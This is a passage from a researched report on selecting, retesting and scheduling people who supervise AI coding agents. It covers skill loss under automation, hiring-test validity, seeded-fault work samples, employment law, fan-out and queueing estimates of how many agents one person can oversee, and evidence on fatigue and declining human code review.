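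*Leadership Skills*, a July 2025 summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a correlation of .81 between leading agents and leading people, corrected for measurement error. Without that correction, it was still .67. Adjusting for typing speed, fluid intelligence and skill at solving similar puzzles alone lowered the two figures to .69 and .52, so puzzle-solving ability doesn't fully explain the correlation between the two tests.

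The summary also attributes more than half of the variation in team performance to the leader. This probably overstates the leader's importance, because the calculation uses a separate average for each leader, based on only six teams. Even if all leaders were equally good, chance differences would account for about a sixth of the variation. Weidmann and colleagues estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average improves team performance by about 0.65 standard deviations, which implies a share closer to 42%.

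Better leaders asked more questions and took more conversational turns, but they didn't write significantly more words. With AI teams, a leader who took one standard deviation more turns than average scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher on leadership, and the figure for questions was 0.15. Each habit accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variance in leadership scores, and the experiment didn't test whether teaching people to ask more questions would make them better leaders.

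The experiment measures how well someone coordinates a team, a skill that helps a developer divide up tickets or get an agent to state its assumptions. It is weak evidence of how well someone finds hidden faults. Some clues ruled out an answer and others were irrelevant, but the researchers didn't plant false ones, so a leader could succeed by collecting the missing facts. A supervisor has to notice when an answer that looks complete is wrong. Asking the billing agent whether its work is correct may not help much unless the question mentions refunds.

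Overconfident people were also more willing to lead AI teams (a correlation of .29). Leaders who judged their own performance more accurately tended to do better, although with AI teams the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (.16, p = .08). An employer who relies on volunteers may therefore get too many people who overrate themselves.

### How automation removes practice

Even a good supervisor may lose the skill that a hiring test measured. Bainbridge argues that automation leaves people responsible for stepping in but takes away the practice they need to do it well. An operator who used to control a factory process smoothly may become clumsy after months of watching a machine do it. The operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

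Bainbridge makes the same argument about knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they could rely on skills their successors would never get to develop. Developers who learned to program before agents existed may be in the same position as those first supervisors.

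Operators also lose track of what is currently happening. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state, and someone who suddenly has to take over lacks that preparation. The 2025 air traffic experiment fits this account, since students stepped in faster after failures when the automation had only highlighted possible conflicts than when it had been resolving them. This delay differs from skill loss because it can appear on the first day.

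### Measured skill loss

The best measurements of lasting skill loss come from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI systems can now mark possible growths on the screen. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that measured how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, when working without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

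The drop is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, but the study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of it.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

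| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while using AI, but after adjustment for patient differences, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, though, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to about 23%.

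Pedersen and colleagues offer a reason for the different results. The Polish doctors did their unaided procedures during a period when they were also using AI, while the Norwegian doctors did theirs after they no longer had it. Skill may therefore decline during regular use and recover afterwards. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to supervisors, because they work with agents every day.

AI may also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) evaluated six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences between the trainees could easily explain this. A system that marks a growth on the screen also gives the doctor an example to learn from, and the doctor still carries out the procedure. A coding agent can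 do most of the programming itself, so Bainbridge's argument probably applies more strongly to developers. In an interview before Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, one person said "my coding skills are getting rusty", but that is only an impression.

### Repeating the skill test

A hiring test measures skill before someone has spent months supervising agents, so employers need to repeat it. The supervisor should take the retest without AI help, which could mask a loss of skill, and during a normal working period, because skill might recover during a break from agents. The apparent decline in Poland emerged within three months, so retesting after three months is a sensible starting point, though nobody has established the best interval.

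Each test needs new problems of similar difficulty, or people may score higher by remembering the answers. It should cover both finding and repairing faults, since someone may keep one skill and lose the other. Work-sample tests, in which people do a realistic piece of the job, suit this purpose.

One person's results will rarely show a small decline. Even in the Norwegian trial, where most doctors completed dozens of procedures in each period, none of the 13 individual changes was clearly larger than chance could produce. By the earlier formula for comparing two catch rates, two tests with 40 faults each have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40%, but would often miss smaller falls. Pooling results from 20 supervisors, each facing 40 faults per test, would give about the same chance of detecting an average fall of seven percentage points.

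An employer who sees such a fall across the group should give everyone more practice, because the results won't reliably show who has lost the most skill. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on work in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't possible. A developer could complete one small ticket a week without an agent, or find a planted fault in an unfamiliar program. The practice should include problems the person hasn't seen before, because the failures that most need a skilled supervisor are often those that no written procedure covers.

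## Building and checking a selection procedure

The tests described so far overlap, so an employer could spend two days giving a candidate all of them and learn little from most of the second day. A workable procedure has six steps. The employer analyses the job, picks a few predictors, builds a work sample, tries the predictors and work sample on current staff, sets a cut score, and later compares people's scores with how well they catch faults at work.

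### Start with the faults people miss

An employer can begin by collecting agents' faults that got past a supervisor and sorting them by the five kinds of error described earlier. Suppose a software firm finds 20 faults: 13 got through because nobody tested the right case, as with the refunds, four because an agent's question went unanswered, and three because of bad repairs. For this firm, reasoning and knowledge of the work matter most. If unanswered questions had caused 13 of the faults, attention control and switching would deserve more weight. Severity matters too, since one deleted database can do more harm than a dozen wrong labels.

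Such a list contains only faults that someone eventually noticed, so the firm should also have an independent reviewer inspect a random sample of approved work. The analysis should record how many agents each person runs, how long the outputs are, and whether people may keep notes or use another AI system to check something. The work sample has to have the same conditions.

### Choosing predictors that add something

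Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reanalysed earlier summaries of research on hiring tests and concluded that the tests remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explained what this means for employers. The table below gives some of their figures. Validity should be higher than the value in the third column in about nine settings in ten.

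| Predictor | Average validity | Low-end validity | Black–White gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | .18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | .23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | .33 | .21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | .31 | .13 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .21 | .02 | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | −.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | .07 | −.07 | 0.49 |

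The highest-ranked predictors mostly resemble the job itself. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. For this job, a useful question might be, "Tell me about a time you found a mistake in work that had passed its checks."

These studies predicted overall job performance, which includes teamwork and reliability as well as accuracy and was usually rated by a manager. This probably makes interviews look better at predicting who will catch hidden faults than they are, and reasoning tests look worse. The same problem affects a newer estimate of .23 for cognitive ability, from a paper covering 113 studies conducted this century. The paper suggests that the figure fell partly because modern definitions of performance give more weight to working with others.

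A second test is worth adding only if it predicts something the first one misses. If two tests have the same validity, r, and correlate with each other at c, the best combination of them has a validity of:

r × √[2 ÷ (1 + c)]

Two tests with validities of .30 have a combined validity of about .33 if they correlate at .70 with each other, and .39 if they correlate at .20. The correlation between working memory and reasoning tests is closer to .70. Mashburn and colleagues describe a military test battery that strongly predicted multitasking on its own but added almost nothing to the prediction once researchers had accounted for attention control and fluid intelligence.

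Sackett and colleagues found something similar when they combined six common predictors. The conscientiousness questionnaire received a weight of about zero (−.04), presumably because the other measures already covered what it could predict. Dropping the cognitive ability test lowered the set's validity only from .61 to .56. Under the older estimates, it would have fallen from .66 to .46.

For people supervising coding agents, a reasonable starting set is a ten-minute reasoning test, a short test of job knowledge, a structured interview and a work sample. An attention or memory test is worth adding only if the job analysis shows many missed signals, or if the employer's own data show that it improves prediction. Someone should supervise the reasoning test, since candidates taking it at home could have an AI model solve the puzzles.

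### A work sample with several agents

The work sample combines the interrupted review and the unequal agents from earlier sections. A candidate oversees three recorded agents, which hand in short pieces of work, some with planted errors, and occasionally stop to ask questions.

The length of the test depends on how much people differ in their ability to detect faults. If true detection rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the faults are equally hard, the test needs about 32 faults for its scores to reach a reliability of .70. A half-day session could hold 80 outputs, 32 of them faulty, at three minutes each. At a realistic fault rate of 5%, the same number of faults would require 640 outputs and 32 hours. Because the employer therefore has to accept an unrealistically high fault rate, the scores should be used to compare candidates but not to predict what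 share of faults they would catch at work.

A recording can't respond when a candidate steps in, so for a handful of the faults, the candidate should get an editable copy of the work and try to repair it. An independent check can then run on the result. The employer should score detection, false alarms, repairs and neglected questions separately.

Four hours is a lot to ask of an applicant. Employers should pay for the time, offer practice with the interface, and invite only people who have passed the short tests.

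### What aviation selection can offer

Aviation has decades of experience choosing people for monitoring jobs, but a test that improves prediction for one job may add little for another. In 2013, the US Navy added tracking, attention and spatial tests to its battery for choosing pilots. Mashburn and colleagues cite research by Nye and colleagues in which these tests improved the prediction of student pilots' flight performance over the older knowledge tests alone. In Mashburn and colleagues' own laboratory study, similar tests were also related to performance on simulated work, but attention control accounted for the whole relationship.

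Drone pilot selection has a similar limitation. The US Air Force chooses drone pilots partly by the aptitude scores it uses for pilots of crewed aircraft, and those scores depend on skills that someone reading an agent's code doesn't need.

Air traffic control is a closer match, because controllers have to notice conflicts that nobody has pointed out. In the simulations described earlier, fluid intelligence and skill at spotting conflicts by hand both predicted how well people did. But these results may not apply equally to working controllers, who have already passed selection and long training. Their employers also often measure success in training, which mostly shows who learns to do the job by hand.

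The US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure is still a useful model. The agency tried its AT-SAT test battery on working air traffic controllers before using it to hire, and later reweighted the tests to reduce score differences between groups.

### Trying the tests on current staff

A trial on 20 current supervisors can show whether the instructions make sense, whether the faults are fair, and whether everyone scores close to the maximum, but it is too small to establish validity. If the trial found a correlation of .30 between the work sample and faults caught on the job, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.16 to .66. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30.

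Applicants also try harder than current staff and have more reason to exaggerate in interviews. Current staff have already been through a hiring process, which can leave them with similar test scores. This is called range restriction, and it limits how well the scores can explain why some staff perform better than others.

The effect is large when an employer hires strictly by the test. Taking the top 30% of applicants cuts the standard deviation of test scores by almost half. A validity of .50 among all applicants would then appear as about .28 among those hired, and .30 would appear as .16. If r is the correlation among those hired and U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people hired, the usual estimate for all applicants is:

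corrected correlation = rU ÷ √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

Researchers disagree about when to use this correction. About 80% of the studies in the summaries that Sackett and colleagues examined were concurrent, meaning they tested current employees, who had almost never been hired using the test under study. Earlier researchers had often estimated U from studies of applicants and applied it to all the studies, including the concurrent ones.

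Suppose a firm hired the 30% of applicants who scored highest on an interview that correlates .30 with a reasoning test. The standard deviation of the staff's reasoning scores would be only about 3% smaller than the applicants'. If the test correlated .25 with the staff's performance, that correlation would need almost no correction. Using the U from direct selection by the test (1.94) would raise it to .45.

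Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, for example when the original hiring method correlated above .70 with the test and the employer hired at most a tenth of applicants. They consider it implausible that the average study meets both conditions. In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, they also support correcting whenever the necessary information exists. Another critic argues that their estimate for cognitive ability is too low because it does not account for job complexity.

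There are strong arguments against applying one correction to every study, but the right amount of correction for a particular job remains uncertain. A software firm that hires one applicant in fifty after hours of puzzle-like interviews may come closer to Oh, Le and Roth's conditions than most employers do. The firm can avoid much of the dispute by keeping the test scores of all applicants, including those it rejects, and measuring the range restriction directly.

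### How much selection improves detection

The average gain from choosing people by a test is:

gain = validity × average test score of those hired × standard deviation of performance

In a large group of applicants, the top 30% on the test have an average score about 1.16 standard deviations above that of all applicants. If the test's validity is .30, hiring them raises average performance by .30 × 1.16, or about 0.35 standard deviations. If applicants' true detection rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 12 points, those hired would average about 74%. With a validity of .50, they would average about 77%.

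| Who gets hired | Gain with validity .30 | Gain with validity .50 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of many applicants | 4.2 points | 7.0 points |
| Best of three applicants | 3.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Best of two applicants | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Top 80% of many applicants | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |

An employer with few applicants gains little even from a good test, so advertising the job more widely may help more than adding another predictor. The table shows gains over hiring at random, which few employers do. A firm that already uses an unstructured interview with a validity of .19 would gain about 4.3 points, rather than seven, by switching to a procedure with a validity of .50 and still hiring the top 30% of applicants.

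The four-point improvement reduces the faults that get through from 30 in every 100 to about 26, which could be valuable over thousands of outputs. Most of the problem would remain, because even supervisors chosen by a procedure with a validity of .50 would miss nearly a quarter of the faults.

### Setting the cut score

Suppose 100 people apply for 30 jobs, and the employer wants to hire the 30 who would be best at catching faults. Choosing at random would select nine of them on average. A procedure with a validity of .30 would select about 13. One with a validity of .50 would select about 16 and still reject 14.

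A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence against a person. With a validity of .30, a candidate who scores one standard deviation below average has an expected detection rate of 66% and a 38% chance of outperforming the average applicant. The first round of short tests should have a lenient cut. Passing 60 of the 100 applicants would lose about eight of the best 30, and the work sample could then distinguish among those 60 more accurately.

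The work sample can also have a minimum standard. A common way to set one is the Angoff method, in which people who know the job estimate the chance that a barely acceptable supervisor would find each seeded error. The sum of these chances is the number of errors a candidate must find to pass. The experts should also set a limit on false alarms, or a candidate could pass by flagging everything. Testing current staff can help check the standard, because one that several trusted supervisors fail is probably too high.

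With 32 faults, the typical error in a detection score is about eight percentage points. Someone who scores 58% when the pass mark is 60% could easily be good enough, so the employer should test candidates near the pass mark on a second set of faults before deciding.

### Checking people after they start

Candidates usually try their hardest during a four-hour test. Sackett and colleagues distinguish this maximum performance from typical performance, which also depends on how much effort people make over months. A supervisor who knows how to check a refund may stop doing it after a few months. The procedure should therefore be judged by the seeded errors that supervisors catch in ordinary work, over perhaps six months. Managers shouldn't know the hiring scores, because they might assign harder work to people who scored well or rate them more generously.

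Range restriction makes this check harder. If a validity of .30 shrinks to .16 among those hired, an employer needs about 300 people instead of 85 for an 80% chance of detecting it. Only a very large employer, or several using the same tests, could test that many. A smaller employer should rely mainly on published evidence and let its own results adjust that evidence slightly. It should also give the predictors simple weights chosen in advance, because weights fitted to 20 people would mostly reflect chance.

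### Differences between groups and US law

The gaps in the predictor table are averages, but they show that the choice of test can strongly affect who gets hired. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut score that admits 30% of White applicants would admit about 9% of Black applicants on cognitive ability tests, where the gap is 0.79 standard deviations. A cut score set the same way for structured interviews would admit about 23%. Work samples have a gap nearly as large as cognitive tests, so an employer can't assume that a realistic test will produce equal pass rates.

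Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, allows lawsuits over tests that appear neutral but screen out some groups more than others. The applicant must first show that the test causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. For a job supervising AI agents, dropping a cognitive test that barely improves the prediction of job performance might be such an alternative.

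Federal guidelines from 1978 describe how employers can validate tests that have unequal effects across groups. One way is to show that scores predict job performance (criterion-related validity). Another is to show that the test represents important parts of the job (content validity), which suits a work sample at a firm too small for a statistical study.

The federal government is now abandoning these rules. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion that calls the validation requirements unlawful and aptitude tests "presumptively job-related". Effective 31 July, the federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, though agencies must still use job-related tests, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal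 Hiring Regulations*.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, has been preparing to withdraw its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. An official agenda described in the National Law Review projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. As of early December, the commission does not appear to have published a final rule.

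Private employers would be unwise to stop validating tests. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't change Title VII or end claims brought by individuals or under state law. It also doesn't bind the courts, and part of its constitutional argument rests on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

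Employers should look for unfair effects before they use a test to make decisions. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after White candidates did better, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination. Title VII also forbids setting different cut scores by race or sex. An employer can choose different tests or change how much each counts, but should do so while still trying out the procedure.

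### Age and attention disorders

Older adults tend to respond more slowly, so a 90-second attention test may put them at a disadvantage for a job where speed hardly matters. The main studies of the Squared tests recruited people aged 18 to 35, so it is uncertain how well the tests predict the performance of a 55-year-old developer. US law allows some claims over practices that disproportionately affect workers aged 40 or older, though two federal appeals courts have ruled that job applicants can't bring them. The Office of Legal Counsel opinion expressly leaves age claims aside.

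Attention disorders raise a harder problem because the tests may measure the abilities the disorder affects. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally requires employers to make reasonable adjustments to tests and to show that any test that screens out disabled people is necessary for the job. It also bars medical examinations before a job offer, so an employer should avoid tests designed to diagnose attention disorders.

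As a guide, a candidate should have any adjustment during the work sample that the job could also include, such as a quiet room, a written checklist or short breaks. Extra time makes little sense on an attention test scored by speed. The employer could leave that test out for a candidate who needs extra time and rely on the work sample, which shows whether the person catches faults with the support they would have on the job.

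### What European law requires of overseers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The law doesn't prescribe a cognitive test. A work sample result and a training record would be sensible evidence of competence, but the organisation also needs to give supervisors the authority to stop an agent, even when this delays a release.

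These duties don't apply yet. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of the original 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, they start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An AI system that ranks applicants for the supervisor's job would probably count as high-risk, but a coding agent that writes billing tests normally wouldn't.

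A broader EU duty on AI literacy already applies, although it has been weaker since July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking account of their experience and the setting, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU employment law separately restricts tests that put older or disabled applicants at an unjustified disadvantage.

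### When selection isn't worth the trouble

The value of a selection procedure depends on how many people an employer hires and how long they stay. Suppose each supervisor faces 500 faulty outputs a year and the procedure raises the detection rate by 4.2 percentage points, which is 21 extra catches. Building and running it takes 400 hours. A team that hires two people for a year each would get 42 extra catches, and each catch would have to save nearly ten hours of work to make up for those 400 hours. For a company that hires 20 people who stay two years, each catch would have to save only about half an hour.

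The job may change while an employer is hiring enough people for a statistical study and following them for six months. A new model may make different mistakes, and the firm may change how many agents each person runs. The reasoning test will probably stay useful longer than the work sample, whose seeded errors need replacing whenever the agents stop making them. An employer that expects to redesign the role before it can learn anything from the first group should skip the study and use a short trial of the current work.

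Small teams often have better options than testing. They can let several people try the role, plant errors in the work each person checks, and tell each person what they missed. For the riskiest work, such as payments, they can also add a second reviewer. Two people who each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated. The real figure would be lower, because both are likely to miss the same hard faults. The improvement could still be several times the four-point gain from selection.

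## Setting the number of agents and the hours on watch

A carefully chosen supervisor can still miss the refund error if five other agents are waiting or it is late in a ten-hour day. An employer can change the load and the hours for all its current supervisors. A simple formula gives a first estimate of how many agents one person can serve, but it only counts how many checks fit into an hour and doesn't measure their quality. To set the number safely, an employer also has to find out when people start missing more faults.

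### Calculating fan-out

Researchers first worked out fan-out for ground robots. Suppose an agent runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs a check that takes three. Each agent uses three minutes of the supervisor's time in every 15, so five agents would fill it completely. In general:

fan-out = (time an agent runs alone + time a check takes) ÷ time a check takes

A supervisor who returns to a session also has to remember what it was about. If that adds a minute to each check, fan-out falls to (12 + 4) ÷ 4, or 4. Four agents would still leave no time to think or talk to a colleague. If the supervisor should be busy at most 70% of the time, the limit becomes 4 × 0.70, or 2.8 agents. Two agents would keep the supervisor busy 50% of the time, and three would take 75%.

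The 70% ceiling comes largely from a 2007 experiment in which Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. Performance was significantly worse with 16, and they proposed that such a drop could be expected when people are busy more than 70% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites that experiment among several that support the figure. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 people in which vehicles waited longer for attention when the person was busier. This could mean that performance declines gradually, so an employer should treat 70% as a rough planning margin.

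The margin has to cover everything else the person does. If a developer spends a fifth of the day on meetings and messages, only 50% is left for agents, and the limit in the example drops to two. Busy time is also hard to measure. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from cursor movements when someone was working on a particular drone, but not when the person had finished reorienting. A developer who reads code for five minutes without touching the mouse would look idle by that measure.

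### Adding the time agents wait

An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = time an agent runs alone ÷ (time a check takes + waiting time) + 1

If agents wait two minutes on average, the example gives 12 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1 = 3 agents. Applying the 70% ceiling to this result as well would partly count the same problem twice, because agents wait longer when the supervisor is busier.

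Cummings and Mitchell measured how long simulated drones waited for attention when 12 people each supervised four of them attacking targets on a schedule. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds when the person was busy with another drone. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much of the work the software did. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the two kinds of waiting is large. This suggests that employers may raise capacity more by improving alerts than by speeding up checking.

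One version of the software warned people about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes to avoid them. People unexpectedly became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A tool that helps developers plan their agents' work could have the same effect.

In their maze study, Crandall and Cummings compared both formulas with the number of robots at which people did best, which was between four and six. The formula that corrects for waiting gave consistent estimates, but they were too low. The simpler formula gave higher estimates when people had more robots, and was about right for those with six or eight. People with only two robots kept changing the robots' routes, which shortened the time each robot ran alone. A developer with a single agent may interfere in the same way, so an employer should time runs and checks while people supervise about as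 many agents as the job will involve.

### Why the formula overestimates capacity for AI agents

A developer can easily stop halfway through a check of the billing tests, which nobody in the maze study could do when searching the map for an object. If checks shrink from three minutes to one, the formula gives (12 + 1) ÷ 1, or 13 agents instead of five, even if the developer has stopped trying refunds.

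Some evidence suggests that checks get shallower as output grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had grown while human reviewers made fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from fleets of automated accounts. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code or more checking by software, so the finding doesn't show how many faults got through.

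Check times also vary widely around their average. If nine checks take two minutes each and the tenth takes 22, the average is four minutes. During the long check, the other agents will probably all finish their 12-minute runs and sit idle. Requests can also cluster for other reasons. A developer who starts three similar tickets after lunch will tend to get them back together, and a broken test server could stop every agent at once.

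Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the effect of ordinary variation. Suppose run times average 12 minutes and checks average four, and both vary randomly, following the exponential distribution that the simplest queueing models assume.

| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for each check | Checks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 1.0 minutes | 7.1 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.4 minutes | 9.8 |
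| 4 | 79% | 4.2 minutes | 11.9 |
| 5 | 89% | 6.5 minutes | 13.3 |

In this calculation, four agents get about 12 checks an hour and each waits longer than its check takes, whereas the simple formula implies 15 checks an hour with no waiting. With waiting included, a fifth agent adds fewer than 1.5 checks an hour. Three agents stay within the 70% ceiling, because an agent that is waiting produces nothing new to check.

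Running agents for longer doesn't necessarily raise the limit. If an agent runs for 24 minutes and its work takes twice as long to check, at 8 minutes, fan-out is still (24 + 8) ÷ 8 = 4. Bodkin and colleagues describe a stage of AI adoption, set out by the creator of Claude Code, in which hundreds or thousands of agents run and people step in only for exceptions. If one person gave each of 100 agents a four-minute check and stayed within 70% busy time, each agent would have to run alone for about nine and a half hours, and four minutes is very little time to review that much work.

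One person can direct a very large group when each member needs little attention. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a field exercise in which one commander directed more than 100 vehicles and completed the mission. The commander often crossed an estimated overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. Brief overload may therefore do little harm, though this commander didn't have to read and judge a long piece of work from every vehicle.

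### Finding one person's ceiling

People differ in how many machines they can handle, and many don't seem to recognise their own limit. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues gave 16 people two, four, six and eight robots in a version of the maze task (*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, 2011). Average scores were highest with four to six robots, though some people could manage more. Anyone with eight could have scored better by leaving some unused, but only three people did so. Others tended to send in too many and then had to rush some out in the last minute carrying nothing. Supervisors of AI agents may not limit themselves either, particularly if their employer rewards finished tickets.

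An employer can find how many agents a person can reliably supervise by planting errors at a steady rate, starting with two agents, and adding one at a time until the share of errors caught falls. The errors should be equally hard to catch at each load. Because people improve with practice, which could hide the effect of a heavier load, the person should also return to a smaller number of agents at the end or take the loads in different orders.

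Suppose one output in ten is faulty, and a supervisor catches 68% of faults with three agents and 55% with four. At the rates in the queueing table, adding the fourth agent increases the amount of work checked by about 21%, but increases the number of missed faults by about 71%.

Detecting a drop of that size in one supervisor's results would take about 400 hours, because the earlier formula for comparing two catch rates requires about 216 faults at each load. If 12 supervisors shared the test, each would need 18 faults per load, or about 33 hours across both loads. An employer can therefore set a normal number of agents from the group's results and adjust it for individuals using evidence that builds up faster, such as how long urgent questions wait and whether the person opens the requirements before approving work.

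Bodkin and colleagues also suggest testing whether people can explain their work without AI help. Independent auditors at AI laboratories would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it. If those people couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. An employer could do this on a small scale by asking each supervisor once a week to explain one change they approved. A supervisor who can explain the billing function when supervising three agents but not when supervising five is probably approving work they haven't understood.

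Knowledge of the work should also raise the ceiling, because someone who knows the work can check it well in less time. If a person who knows billing needs three minutes for a check that takes a newcomer eight, the simple formula gives five agents for the experienced person and 2.5 for the newcomer. An employer should probably try giving the newcomer fewer agents before concluding that they are a poor supervisor.

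Some evidence supports leaving people spare capacity. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, describes an experiment in which 48 people searched for explosives with simulated robots, alone or in pairs. Each person in a pair ran over 35% fewer robots than someone working alone. In the harder version, they also answered 42% more questions from a "commander" and reported less time pressure. But the pairs found an average of 30.5 mines, compared with 28 for people working alone, so the second person added little to that part of the main task. Whetten and colleagues think the task limited the pairs, because the remaining mines became harder to find.

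### A fatigue survey and a productivity record

The best-known evidence of overload among AI users is a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes mental fatigue caused by using or overseeing too much AI. Of the AI users, 14% reported this fatigue, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026).

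The survey suggests a limit of about three tools. In *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that workers felt more productive with up to three tools and much less productive with four or more. Work that needed a lot of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People with brain fry reported 39% more major errors and 11% more minor ones, according to iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026).

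These figures are weak evidence for a limit of three agents. The survey counted tools as well as agents, so someone running six agents in one program could count as having one tool. All the answers were self-reported, and people can report only the errors they know about. The results are also correlations, and someone in a chaotic job may use more tools, feel more tired and make more mistakes even if the tools cause neither problem. The question about brain fry described the fatigue as the result of excessive AI use, so people had to judge the cause themselves. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group led the research with colleagues from the University of California, Riverside, and consultants have a commercial interest in problems that companies might pay them to solve. The survey is still a reasonable warning that some people feel overloaded.

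Company records give a more favourable picture of productivity. In June 2025, a software firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that become part of a program) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share that undid earlier changes didn't rise. The paper attributes only part of that growth to AI use itself, an increase to about 1.46 times the earlier rate.

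A steady revert rate doesn't show that people caught as many faults as before. If nobody notices that the billing function ignores refunds, the change won't be undone. If a customer complains, a developer may add the missing rule in a new change, which counts as a fix but not a revert. Reverts can also increase without raising the rate. As developers used more AI, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but total output rose faster.

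He and colleagues also found that in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to submit a new feature. This is some evidence against a large, immediate rise in faults. However, this check would miss a fault that another developer fixed or that emerged three months later, and He and colleagues accept that their measures could miss defects, outages and code that has become harder to maintain.

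Meanwhile, the company's developers were checking less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by software rose from 19% to 84%, and the load on each human reviewer doubled. Less checking by people could keep reverts down, because they would notice fewer mistakes.

The study is much better evidence than the survey of how much work people finished, but it recorded how heavily they used AI, not how many agents they ran at once. The two results don't contradict each other, because developers could have doubled their output and also felt exhausted. Neither source measured how many hidden faults people caught, so an employer can't use either to decide how many agents to assign.

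### Breaks, rotation and time of day

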